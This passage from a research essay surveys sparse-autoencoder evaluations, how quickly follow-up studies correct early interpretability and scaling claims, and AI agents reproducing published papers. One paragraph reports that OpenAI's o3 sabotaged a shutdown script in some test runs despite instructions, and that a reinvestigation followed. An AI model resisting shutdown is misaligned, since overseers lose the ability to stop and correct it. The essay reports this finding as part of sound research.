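Anthropic's original study, published in October 2023, included a similar control on a one-layer model, and there the scores did separate the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues also found a clear difference in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew, so Anthropic's reassuring result did not carry over to larger models.

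In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, so that they could check each SAE's dictionary against the truth. In the more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in that data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In a simpler version with equally common directions, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. Reproducing activations well is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right concepts, though how many it finds depends heavily on its design.

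On real models, where nobody knows the true directions, SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

These near-ties make the SAEs seem to have learned less than they did. The rule let a direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point, so the SAEs could still learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the fact-editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variation that the SAE reproduced dropped from 0.85 to 0.58. Random directions do surprisingly well, but they don't match trained ones on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how the field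 evaluates SAEs, and explicitly not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### Did the tests ask the right question?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised the most serious objection to the probing results in a discussion of DeepMind's announcement. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept in the model, might not produce better probes. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and this could be false however good the SAE is.

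A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explained how this could happen. A model may have no single concept for "the second sentence follows from the first". A dense probe can still do fairly well by combining hundreds of weak hints, but a probe limited to a few latents cannot. The commenter also thought it unfair to use the same layer's activations for every task, because a concept might be clear in one layer and scattered in another. Someone who replied agreed in principle but doubted it would make much difference.

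Smith and colleagues had already partly conceded the objection in their write-up, where they said that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. In the discussion, a member of the team answered that people need to detect harmful intent, so a method that fails at it loses part of its practical justification whatever the cause. Both sides can be right. The experiments show that people who want to detect a known property and have labelled examples should use a linear probe, but they provide much less evidence about what to use when people don't know what they are looking for.

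### What SAEs are still good for

Sparse autoencoders have held up best as a tool for finding the unexpected. The question-mark latent is one example. Kantamneni and colleagues also used a punctuation latent to discover that, in a collection of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. In a well-known grammar dataset, a latent for ungrammatical sentences repeatedly conflicted with the official labels. The team had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote contradicted the labels in 25% of cases.

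Even here, baselines did better than expected. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same problems by running an ordinary linear probe over a large body of text and looking at what activated it most. SAEs were still easier to use, because the website Neuronpedia already hosted descriptions of the latents. They could also show several quirks of a dataset separately, while a probe mixes everything into one direction and may hide the second or third most important one.

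Marks thought most of the value of interpretability lay elsewhere, in correcting a model when nobody has data that isolates the problem. He and his colleagues had used SAEs to stop a classifier from relying on gender when predicting people's professions, without any examples labelled by gender. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks took this as a sign that the task had been easier than he thought, and became less confident the approach would work on harder ones. He still thought that, in principle, interpretability could solve a problem that almost no other technique could.

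### Was the retreat an overcorrection?

The essay on the SAE "bubble" calls the retreat an overcorrection, and the tests do not rule this out. Smith and colleagues themselves wrote that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. Later work gives the essay some support.

The strongest support concerns steering. In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen argued that Wu and colleagues had judged SAEs on bad descriptions. They labelled latents by matching them with tags, such as "baseball", that people attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. With these labels, SAE steering came close to the score Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but fell short of prompting. The comparison favours SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best-matching pairs of latents and labels and did not rerun LoRA on the same concepts. Prompting also scored higher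 with the new labels, which suggests that the concepts were easier. The study shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good one for a concept a user needs.

In unlearning, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* answered Farrell and colleagues as early as March 2025 with a more selective way of changing latents. Farrell and colleagues had also suggested trying larger dictionaries, which Hatua, Cano and Subudhi did in November 2026 in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They taught models about invented authors and then suppressed the latents most specific to one author. They divided the damage to knowledge of that author by the damage to knowledge of the others, so a higher ratio was better. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 64,000, the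 ratio rose from 1.08 to 5.52 in GPT-2 Large and from 3.08 to 6.06 in a Llama model with a billion parameters, but fell slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 2.34 to 2.03. Larger dictionaries seem to help larger models, but Hatua and colleagues did not compare SAEs with any other unlearning method, so the 2024 verdict still stands.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (October 2026) did include baselines. It used SAE latents to match the same theorem across different formal proof languages. The latents outscored the model's raw activations by 0.03 to 0.30, depending on the pair of languages, and outscored plain text comparison by more than 0.15 for every pair. On ordinary program code, plain text comparison did better than SAEs in all seven programming languages. The theorem-matching result is the kind that Smith and colleagues had found missing, a useful task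 on which SAEs beat reasonable alternatives, though matching proofs is far from making AI systems safe.

Other work from the second half of 2026 shows that SAEs are now in ordinary use. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) used ready-made SAEs for three families of models to study how language models handle negation. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applied SAEs to a model that predicts the course of diseases and compared them with random and other simple alternatives, but warned that its SAE used more active units than the alternatives did. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored new SAEs on the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.

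Researchers are also working on flaws that the earlier tests exposed. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a design meant to keep the information that probes need, which DeepMind's SAEs had partly lost. Smith and colleagues had asked whether cheaper training could produce acceptable SAEs, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that it can. In one comparison, 100 times as much training data raised a probing score only from 0.719 to 0.735. However, according to the paper, SAEs with similar scores may not contain the same latents.

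### Time, effort and correctness

By March 2025 the wave had settled one of the four kinds of question fairly well, namely whether the method beats simpler ones on a particular task. Existing SAEs did not beat linear probes at detecting a known property with labelled examples. Nor did they beat a well-written prompt at steering, and the rebuttal from Jørgensen and Hansen does not change that result. It remained open whether SAEs are the best tool for discovery, and whether some future version could break a model down into its true concepts. Smith and colleagues doubted that such a set of concepts exists.

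The agreement between the tests is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because the tests shared researchers and models. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Arthur Conmy worked on both the DeepMind study and the unlearning paper. All four groups relied mainly on Gemma models, usually with SAEs from Gemma Scope, so a weakness in those SAEs could have affected every result. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on a Llama model with SAEs from another group. Several of these researchers had also put a lot of work into SAEs and had hoped for a different answer, which makes the results more credible.

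Nobody has counted the researcher time that went into the wave. The comparison of eight designs suggests that much of the work in 2024 reduced reconstruction error without making SAEs much more useful. Smith and colleagues recommended much less work of that kind in future. The wave also produced free SAEs and software that researchers were still using in 2026, but it is hard to say how much of that a smaller group would have built.

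The wave's findings have held up well so far. No later study has overturned the probing results, and the partial corrections on steering change only how far SAEs appear to trail other methods. It is harder to judge whether the wave led researchers to give up on SAEs wrongly, but the field did not really abandon them. DeepMind moved people to other work, while many others continued working on SAEs.

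The answers could have come sooner. The dates below count from Anthropic's first paper.

| Date | Months elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 0 | Anthropic compares trained and random one-layer models |
| May 2024 | 7 | Makelov, Lange and Nanda propose better evaluations |
| August 2024 | 10 | DeepMind releases Gemma Scope |
| October 2024 | 12 | Farrell and colleagues test unlearning |
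| January 2025 | 15 | Wu and colleagues test steering; Heap and colleagues test random models |
| February 2025 | 16 | Kantamneni and colleagues test probing on 113 datasets |
| March 2025 | 17 | Smith and colleagues report on harmful intent, and DeepMind lowers the priority of SAEs |
| February 2026 | 28 | Korznikov and colleagues test near-random SAEs |
| May 2026 | 31 | Jørgensen and Hansen reply on steering |

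Linear probes were years old when the wave began, so anyone with an SAE and a labelled dataset could have compared the two. The SAEs for a 9-billion-parameter model were freely available from August 2024, so DeepMind's probing test was possible about seven months before it appeared. Researchers could have run the random controls even earlier, because the idea dates from the first month of the wave and each SAE in the study by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

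A negative result in early 2024 would have convinced fewer people, though. Supporters could have replied that the designs were immature and that the next one would fix the problem, and six new designs did appear that spring and summer. Kantamneni and colleagues could rebut this only because the new designs existed and had not clearly helped, so some of the engineering was needed for a convincing answer. Even so, the field could probably have settled the probing question around the end of 2024, a few months earlier than it did, if more of the people building new designs had tested the existing ones against a linear probe.

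## How quickly do follow-up studies correct mistaken first claims?

The main comparisons between sparse autoencoders and simpler methods came 12 to 17 months after the first results. Strong replies to other claims have come sooner, after between a few days and a year in the seven well-known cases below (five from 2022 and 2023, two from 2025). Most of these replies corrected only part of the claim, and some contained mistakes of their own.

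### Do abilities appear suddenly in larger models?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion. If dangerous abilities arrive the same way, tests on today's models might give no warning of them.

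The best-known reply came ten months later, in April 2023. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. If each token is right with probability p, and a score of 1 requires all L tokens to be right, then

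accuracy ≈ p^L

while the average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). Suppose that an answer has five tokens and that p rises steadily with model size, from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The number of wrong tokens falls just as steadily, from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0. Accuracy stays near zero and then shoots up, from 0.03% to 1%, 8%, 33% and 100%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on two arithmetic tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They kept the models' answers but changed the scoring from all-or-nothing accuracy to the number of token edits needed to correct each answer, and the jumps became smooth improvements. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance, which a short test had been too coarse to show. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent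 abilities. They also created "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

The reply turned an older suspicion into predictions that could have failed. According to Berti and colleagues, Wei and colleagues had already noticed that a smoother measure often removed the jump, and had listed four tasks on which it did not.

The paper also claimed less than its publicity did. It says that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. But in an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer says that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

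Later work supports the cautious version. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes and found jumps on two knowledge tests even with smooth metrics. Berti and colleagues also criticise the token-counting metric. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. This makes the metric a poor measure of arithmetic skill, although it may still help forecast when accuracy will rise.

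*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The researchers trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, identical except for their random starting points. Near the size at which an ability appeared, the results fell into two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing. The chance of success rose smoothly with size. A curve drawn from one model per size can therefore look abrupt or smooth by luck. In a second experiment, on partly retrained language models, the clusters remained visible under a continuous metric. Nobody has run this test on large models trained from scratch, because training hundreds of them would cost too much.

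The choice of metric explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all. The first strong reply came after ten months, and the account that fits both sets of results came after 32 months.

### Three claims about the inside of models

In February 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where a model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle's city, they used a technique called causal tracing. They scrambled the activations for the words "Space Needle" until the model stopped answering "Seattle", then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to the middle layers. When ROME rewrote weights there, the model gave the new answer, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the fact.

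Eleven months later, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They edited facts at different layers of GPT-J, an open model, and tested whether edits worked better where tracing had located each fact. Some layers were much better for editing than others, but knowing the tracing result for a particular fact added almost nothing to predictions of how well an edit would work. ROME still changes facts, but its success isn't evidence about where the model stores them. Wang and Veitch (2025) strengthened the point in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* with a case in which the best edits at randomly chosen places changed a model's behaviour as much as retraining the whole model.

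The second claim concerned a model's knowledge. In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones without any labels. For each yes-or-no question, it takes the model's activations for the question answered "yes" (x⁺) and answered "no" (x⁻), and adjusts the probe p to make this quantity small:

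loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one of the answers is true. The second prevents the probe from giving both answers a probability of one half. Across six models and ten datasets, the resulting probe was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly.

But truth is only one of many properties that fit this description. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* in December 2023. For example, a probe could give "yes" a 1 and "no" a 0 when the question contains the word "banana", and do the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, although the probe would have learned nothing about truth. In experiments, when they added random words to the end of the questions, CCS often learned to detect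 those words. It also often learned the opinion of a character called Alice when they added that opinion.

That reply came 12 months after the original paper, but an earlier one, Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), took only seven. It reported that CCS probes failed to generalise in very basic ways. The measured lag therefore depends partly on which reply counts as the correction. The earlier study showed that the method failed in particular tests, while Farquhar and colleagues explained why the loss alone could never pick out knowledge. Their proof leaves open whether the loss could do so with an extra condition.

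The third case is a dispute about a correction. Researchers often test what a part of a network does by patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another and seeing how the output changes. Some methods patch only one direction in the activations. In November 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching a single direction can give a misleading answer.

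A network with three neurons shows how. The first neuron copies the input x but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0 but would affect the output if it became active. The third also copies x, and it alone determines the output as long as the second stays at 0. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so an input of 1 gives neuron values of 1, 0 and 1 and an output of 1. An input of 5 gives values of 5, 0 and 5 and an output of 5.

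Patching from the second run into the first, along the direction that mixes the first two neurons equally, changes the neurons from 1, 0 and 1 to 3, 2 and 1, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction combines a neuron that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive, yet it seems to control the output completely. Makelov and colleagues also linked this effect to fact editing, which offered an explanation for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues had found.

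Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2024) published a response two months later, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They objected that the definition of an illusion would also label intuitive and correct explanations as illusions. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their patches. Several members of Wu's group had developed the main method under criticism, so they knew it well but also had a stake in it. They still credited the criticism with moving the field forward. The arithmetic of the three-neuron example is undisputed, but the two groups disagree about when to call such an effect an illusion, and more experiments alone are unlikely to settle that.

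### Three claims about how models behave

Larger models usually do better, but in 2022 a group of researchers offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse, an effect called inverse scaling. They announced four first-round winners in September. In one of the winning tasks, hindsight neglect, the model reads about a person who took a bet and must judge whether taking it was a good decision. Sometimes the person takes a bad bet and wins by luck, and larger models were more likely to be misled by the result.

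In November 2022, about a month later, Jason Wei and three colleagues posted *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*. They ran the tasks on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model trained with five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. On several tasks, performance fell with model size and then recovered. A later version of the paper covered all 11 prize-winning tasks from both rounds. Six showed this U shape, four still got worse with size, and one improved throughout. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered the hindsight questions almost perfectly. The original measurements were right for the models in the contest but poorly predicted how the next generation would perform.

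The shutdown case from 2025 took a little longer. Palisade reported in May that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. DeepMind's interpretability team published its reinvestigation in mid-July, less than two months later. Clearer instructions ended the behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not always in OpenAI's Codex models.

The fastest reply of the seven was also the least reliable. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested step-by-step reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Within days, Alex Lawsen posted a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. It argued that the models had run out of space to write their answers and that some of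 the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Many people shared it as a refutation. Lawsen then explained that he had written it as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

The first objection holds only for the larger puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, n disks require 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen disks need 32,767. If each move takes about ten tokens, the answer needs some 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 that the Apple team allowed. Ten disks need only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, but the models were already failing at around that size.

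Less than a month after the Apple paper, Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When the river-crossing test included only solvable puzzles, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle a few moves at a time. The rebuttal was right about the impossible puzzles but only partly right that the models lacked space. These results concern models from the first half of 2025, and later models are much stronger.

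### What made the quick replies quick

| First claim | Claim | Reply | Lag in months | Where the matter stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities emerge abruptly | June 2022 | April 2023 | 10 | Metrics explain many jumps, but probably not all |
| Tracing shows where to edit a fact | February 2022 | January 2023 | 11 | Editing works, but does not confirm the location |
| CCS finds what a model knows | December 2022 | December 2023 | 12 | The loss alone cannot pick out knowledge |
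| Patching a direction can create an illusion | November 2023 | January 2024 | 2 | The effect is real, its meaning disputed |
| Larger models do worse on some tasks | September 2022 | November 2022 | 1 | Reversed on six of 11 tasks, persists on four |
| Models resist shutdown | May 2025 | July 2025 | 2 | Unclear instructions explain Gemini, perhaps not Codex |
| Reasoning models collapse on large puzzles | June 2025 | June 2025 | Under 1 | Partly an artefact, partly real |

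The four fastest replies needed little new work. One ran an existing model on existing tasks, one reworded a prompt, one checked whether a puzzle had a solution, and one mainly argued about a definition. The slower replies involved a new experimental design or a proof. But easy tests aren't always run quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly rescored answers from models that anyone could query, and their central test was already possible in the summer of 2022.

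Access to the models mattered in almost every case. Schaeffer and colleagues chose GPT-3 because the public could use it. They could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three private models for which others had claimed emergent abilities. Hase and colleagues had an open model whose weights they could edit. Wei's group could correct the inverse scaling results so fast because it worked at Google and had access to PaLM, even though outsiders did not.

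Researchers can also lose access to the models a study used. According to 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, a Chinese news report, a US company used AI agents in July 2026 to audit papers selected for talks at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 92 papers with enough checkable claims, four relied on models that were no longer online, so nobody can now repeat those experiments.

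A claim must also be precise enough to be proved wrong. Farquhar and colleagues could prove a result about CCS because its loss is an exact formula, and Hase and colleagues could test a specific prediction about layers. But security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in 2020 that InstaHide, a prize-winning privacy method, came with no definition of privacy. An attack on it would therefore have had no definite claim to refute.

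### Errors that stay in the literature

The table covers only famous claims that somebody challenged, so it is weak evidence about the typical error. For example, if researchers in a field publish ten mistaken claims and others correct four of them after 1, 2, 10 and 12 months, the average lag is just over six months, but that average leaves out the six claims that nobody has corrected.

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes why many errors last and calls for conferences to publish refutations in a separate track. Schaeffer also led the reply on emergent abilities. Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, which, unlike journals, have no standing editors who can retract a paper or attach a correction. Reviewers have a few weeks to find faults, while NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times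 as many as a decade earlier. Someone who finds an error later has to write a whole paper about it, leave a comment that few people will read, or post it on social media.

In one example, a researcher discovered that a new training algorithm had beaten the standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. He thought the field would not value a paper about this, and never documented it outside Twitter. In another, reinforcement learning researchers re-evaluated more than 16 prominent papers from the previous six years and concluded that many of the supposed improvements were not improvements.

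An error in a formula used in alignment research took more than three years to correct. A common way to improve a model's answers is to generate n of them and keep the one that scores best. In 2020, an influential OpenAI paper on learning from human feedback gave a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, for how far this moves a model from its original behaviour, and later studies relied on it. The formula gives only an upper limit. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, choosing the best of four changes nothing, so the true distance is zero, but the formula gives 0.64. Researchers published the correction in 2024. As far as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues know, nobody has checked whether it changes the results of the studies that relied on the formula.

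Even a published critique may reach few people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argued that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because it relies on real patterns that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, a critique published the same year in the respected online journal Distill, had 2% as many citations as the original by 2025. That gap overstates the harm, because the critique showed only that some such examples are bugs, and many researchers may have cited the original for reasons the critique does not affect. Still, someone who finds the first paper is unlikely to come across the second.

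These examples show that corrections can fail, but not how often. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on anecdotes and personal experience, and several of the refutations they praise are their own. They also describe how critics had to revise their refutation of *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a defence against adversarial examples, after finding errors in their own experiments. NeurIPS now has an official reproducibility track, run by the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (*MLRC 2026*), but its scope is narrower than that of the track Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proposed.

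Two attempts to measure checking suggest that it is rare and that there is plenty to check. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, read ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The count also misses checks made after publication, when most checks happen.

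In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. In the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, the system reported 609 discrepancies, 388 of medium or high severity. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between what the paper describes and what the code does, so they do not show that the papers' conclusions are false. Before this audit, often nobody was responsible for checking for such discrepancies.

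### Can AI agents do the checking?

AI agents could make it affordable to check claims that no human would bother to retest. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they chose in advance one central result to reproduce, a margin of error and a limit on computing time. When a paper came with code, data and trained models, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. When it had to train the model itself, it reproduced 27%. When there was no code and the agent had to rebuild the method from the description, the best rate was 15%. An average run cost about $12, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the strongest agents of 2026 might do considerably better.

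Most of these failures reveal little about the papers. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent rewrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. On the same papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 results and MiniMax-M2.7 only 10, so DeepSeek reproduced at least 17 results that MiniMax did not. In 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the target. Those failures are the most interesting, but no human repeated the experiments, so Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell an agent's mistake from random variation, a difference in hardware or an error in the paper.

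A short calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose that 90% of published results are sound, and that an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. After a failure, the probability that the result is sound is

(0.9 × 0.59) / (0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.85

so the failure has lowered it only from 90% to 85%. With an agent that reproduces 15% of sound results, it would fall to 89%. An agent that reproduced 95% of them would be far more informative, and its failure would bring the probability down to 32%. A success carries more weight even with today's rates, and raises the probability from 90% to almost 99% for the agent at 41%.

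Agents can do much better when they work with a single well-documented type of data. In a benchmark called SEER-Repro, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, used an agent to repeat 20 medical papers based on a US cancer registry. It reproduced 77.4% of their 2,190 separate claims. Liu and colleagues then sorted the 420 claims that it failed to reproduce:

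| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing or revised data | 59.8% |
| Error by the agent | 11.4% |
| Analysis not fully specified in the paper | 11.2% |
| Unavailable software | 6.7% |
| No clear cause | 6.2% |
| Suspected error in grading | 4.8% |

None of these categories is a mistake in the original result, although some mistakes could be hidden among the unexplained failures.

Liu and colleagues also had agents look for reasonable alternative analyses that would change a paper's conclusions. The agents flagged 55 of the 579 findings they had fully reproduced. Experts reviewed ten of the flags and found that nine did not hold up and one needed further review.

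Training might make agents better at this work. Falck, Sabri and colleagues trained an agent called Faraday to recreate figures that they had removed from well-known papers (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026). Faraday is a fairly small model that directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5, to write the code. Faraday scored higher than both GPT-5.5 alone and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from other sciences, which it had not trained on.

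These percentages compare agents with one another, and are not the share of papers that Faraday reproduced. Each attempt lasted at most 60 minutes on one-seventh of a graphics processor, so many were scaled-down versions of the original experiment, and a different result could reflect the smaller scale. The scoring also favours agreement, because an AI judge awards marks for matching the original figure and for supporting the paper's claim. A careful attempt that correctly contradicts a paper could therefore lose marks, though the judge also rewards sound experiments and honesty, which may offset some of that loss.

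In the largest trial so far, Hugging Face invited the public in 2026 to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers, according to a summary of Abid, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. For 242 papers, different teams got conflicting results. Some of the supposed refutations failed under human review, but others exposed real faults, including a flawed theorem about robustness. Several of the papers' authors confirmed the problems and began correcting them.

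## When does a brief failure show that a method does not work?

An AI agent's failure to reproduce a published result is usually only weak evidence against that result, and so is a new method's failure in a shallow first trial. The more likely the trial was to succeed if the method works, the more a failure should count against the method.

Let p be the probability, before the trial, that the method works. Let s be the probability that the trial would reveal this if it does, and assume that a useless method never passes by accident. After one failed trial, the probability that the method works is

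p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

Suppose a method has a 30% chance of working. A failed trial lowers that chance to about 26% if the trial would recognise a working method 20% of the time, and to about 8% if it would do so 80% of the time. Lowering it to 5% would require a trial that recognises a working method about 88% of the time.

Whether to stop also depends on what the method would be worth. In the earlier calculation, a method needed 40 more person-years, all wasted if the method was doomed. At a 30% chance that the method works, continuing is worthwhile if a working method has a net value above about 93 person-years. This threshold rises to 117 after the shallow failure and to 467 after the thorough one. The shallow failure should therefore change the decision only for methods in the narrow range between 93 and 117 person-years.

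Estimating s is the hard part in practice. People who try an idea once and fail tend to conclude that it doesn't work, but Steinhardt warns in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* that they may have tested only "0.1% of the possible implementations". If one in ten ways of carrying out a sound idea would succeed, a first attempt chosen at random has s = 0.1, and its failure lowers the probability that the idea is sound from 30% to only 28%.

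A failure is much stronger evidence against a method when researchers know why it happened. Steinhardt once spent months on several approaches to a problem before he noticed that they were all failing for the same reason, although he had enough data to see this within a couple of weeks. A reason that applies to every version of an idea can rule out the whole idea. For example, the proof by Farquhar and colleagues about contrast-consistent search covers every probe that relies on that method's loss alone. Steinhardt does not consider an idea ruled out when a researcher loses motivation after a few disappointing attempts. When he feels pessimistic about an approach, he tries to show that it cannot work, and if he fails, he often becomes more optimistic.

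### A bad approach or a hard problem

When an approach fails, researchers often cannot tell whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Nicholas Wu (2026) shows mathematically that this uncertainty is a reason to go back to abandoned approaches.

In his model, a solver can pay a fixed cost at any time to think of a new approach. Each approach has a known probability of being valid, but the solver cannot see whether it is valid or flawed. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds after a random time, which is shorter on average if the problem is easy. The solver has a fixed amount of effort to spend at each moment, can divide it among several approaches, and wants to succeed soon.

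If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to work on each approach for the same length of time and then abandon it for good. In that case, failing with one approach gives the solver no information about the others, so the solver never has a reason to return to an earlier one.

If the solver does not know how hard the problem is, every failure also changes how promising the dropped approaches look. Suppose someone is trying keys in an old lock. If the first key won't turn, it is probably the wrong key. But if the second won't turn either, the lock may be stiff, and the first key is worth trying again with more force. In the model, the solver works on the first approach up to a certain limit, then gives the second the same amount of effort. If neither succeeds, the solver works on both equally until each reaches a higher limit, and only then starts a third. The limit keeps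 rising as the number of approaches grows.

Wu gives an example in which each approach has a 75% chance of being valid and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. Valid approaches succeed twice as fast on the easy problem as on the hard one. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06, on the second until 2.12, on both until 2.25, and then on a third. By Wu's formulas, the probability that the first approach is valid falls from 75% to 41% while the solver works on it without success. It then rises to 43% while the solver works on the second, because failure there raises the probability that the problem is hard from 60% to 69%.

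The effect in this example is small, and the solver returns to the first approach only briefly. The solver goes back because a new approach now looks less promising too, and finding one would take effort. The first approach does not become more likely to succeed in the next hour of work, since even a valid approach is slow on a hard problem.

If "hard" means slow but solvable, the solver never stops looking for new approaches, whereas if "hard" means impossible, the solver eventually stops looking and continues only with the approaches already found.

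Nobody knows how hard AI alignment is, so Wu's model supports reconsidering dropped methods later. However, the model has a single solver who forgets nothing and learns only that an attempt has not succeeded yet. Real researchers often find out why a method failed, which can make returning to it pointless. Fields also lose knowledge when people change jobs and their code stops working. And researchers often return to a method because they have better AI models, data or experimental designs, which Wu's model leaves out. Debate and process supervision both did poorly in early tests and better in later ones, which shows how much such improvements can matter.

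### Debate between AI systems

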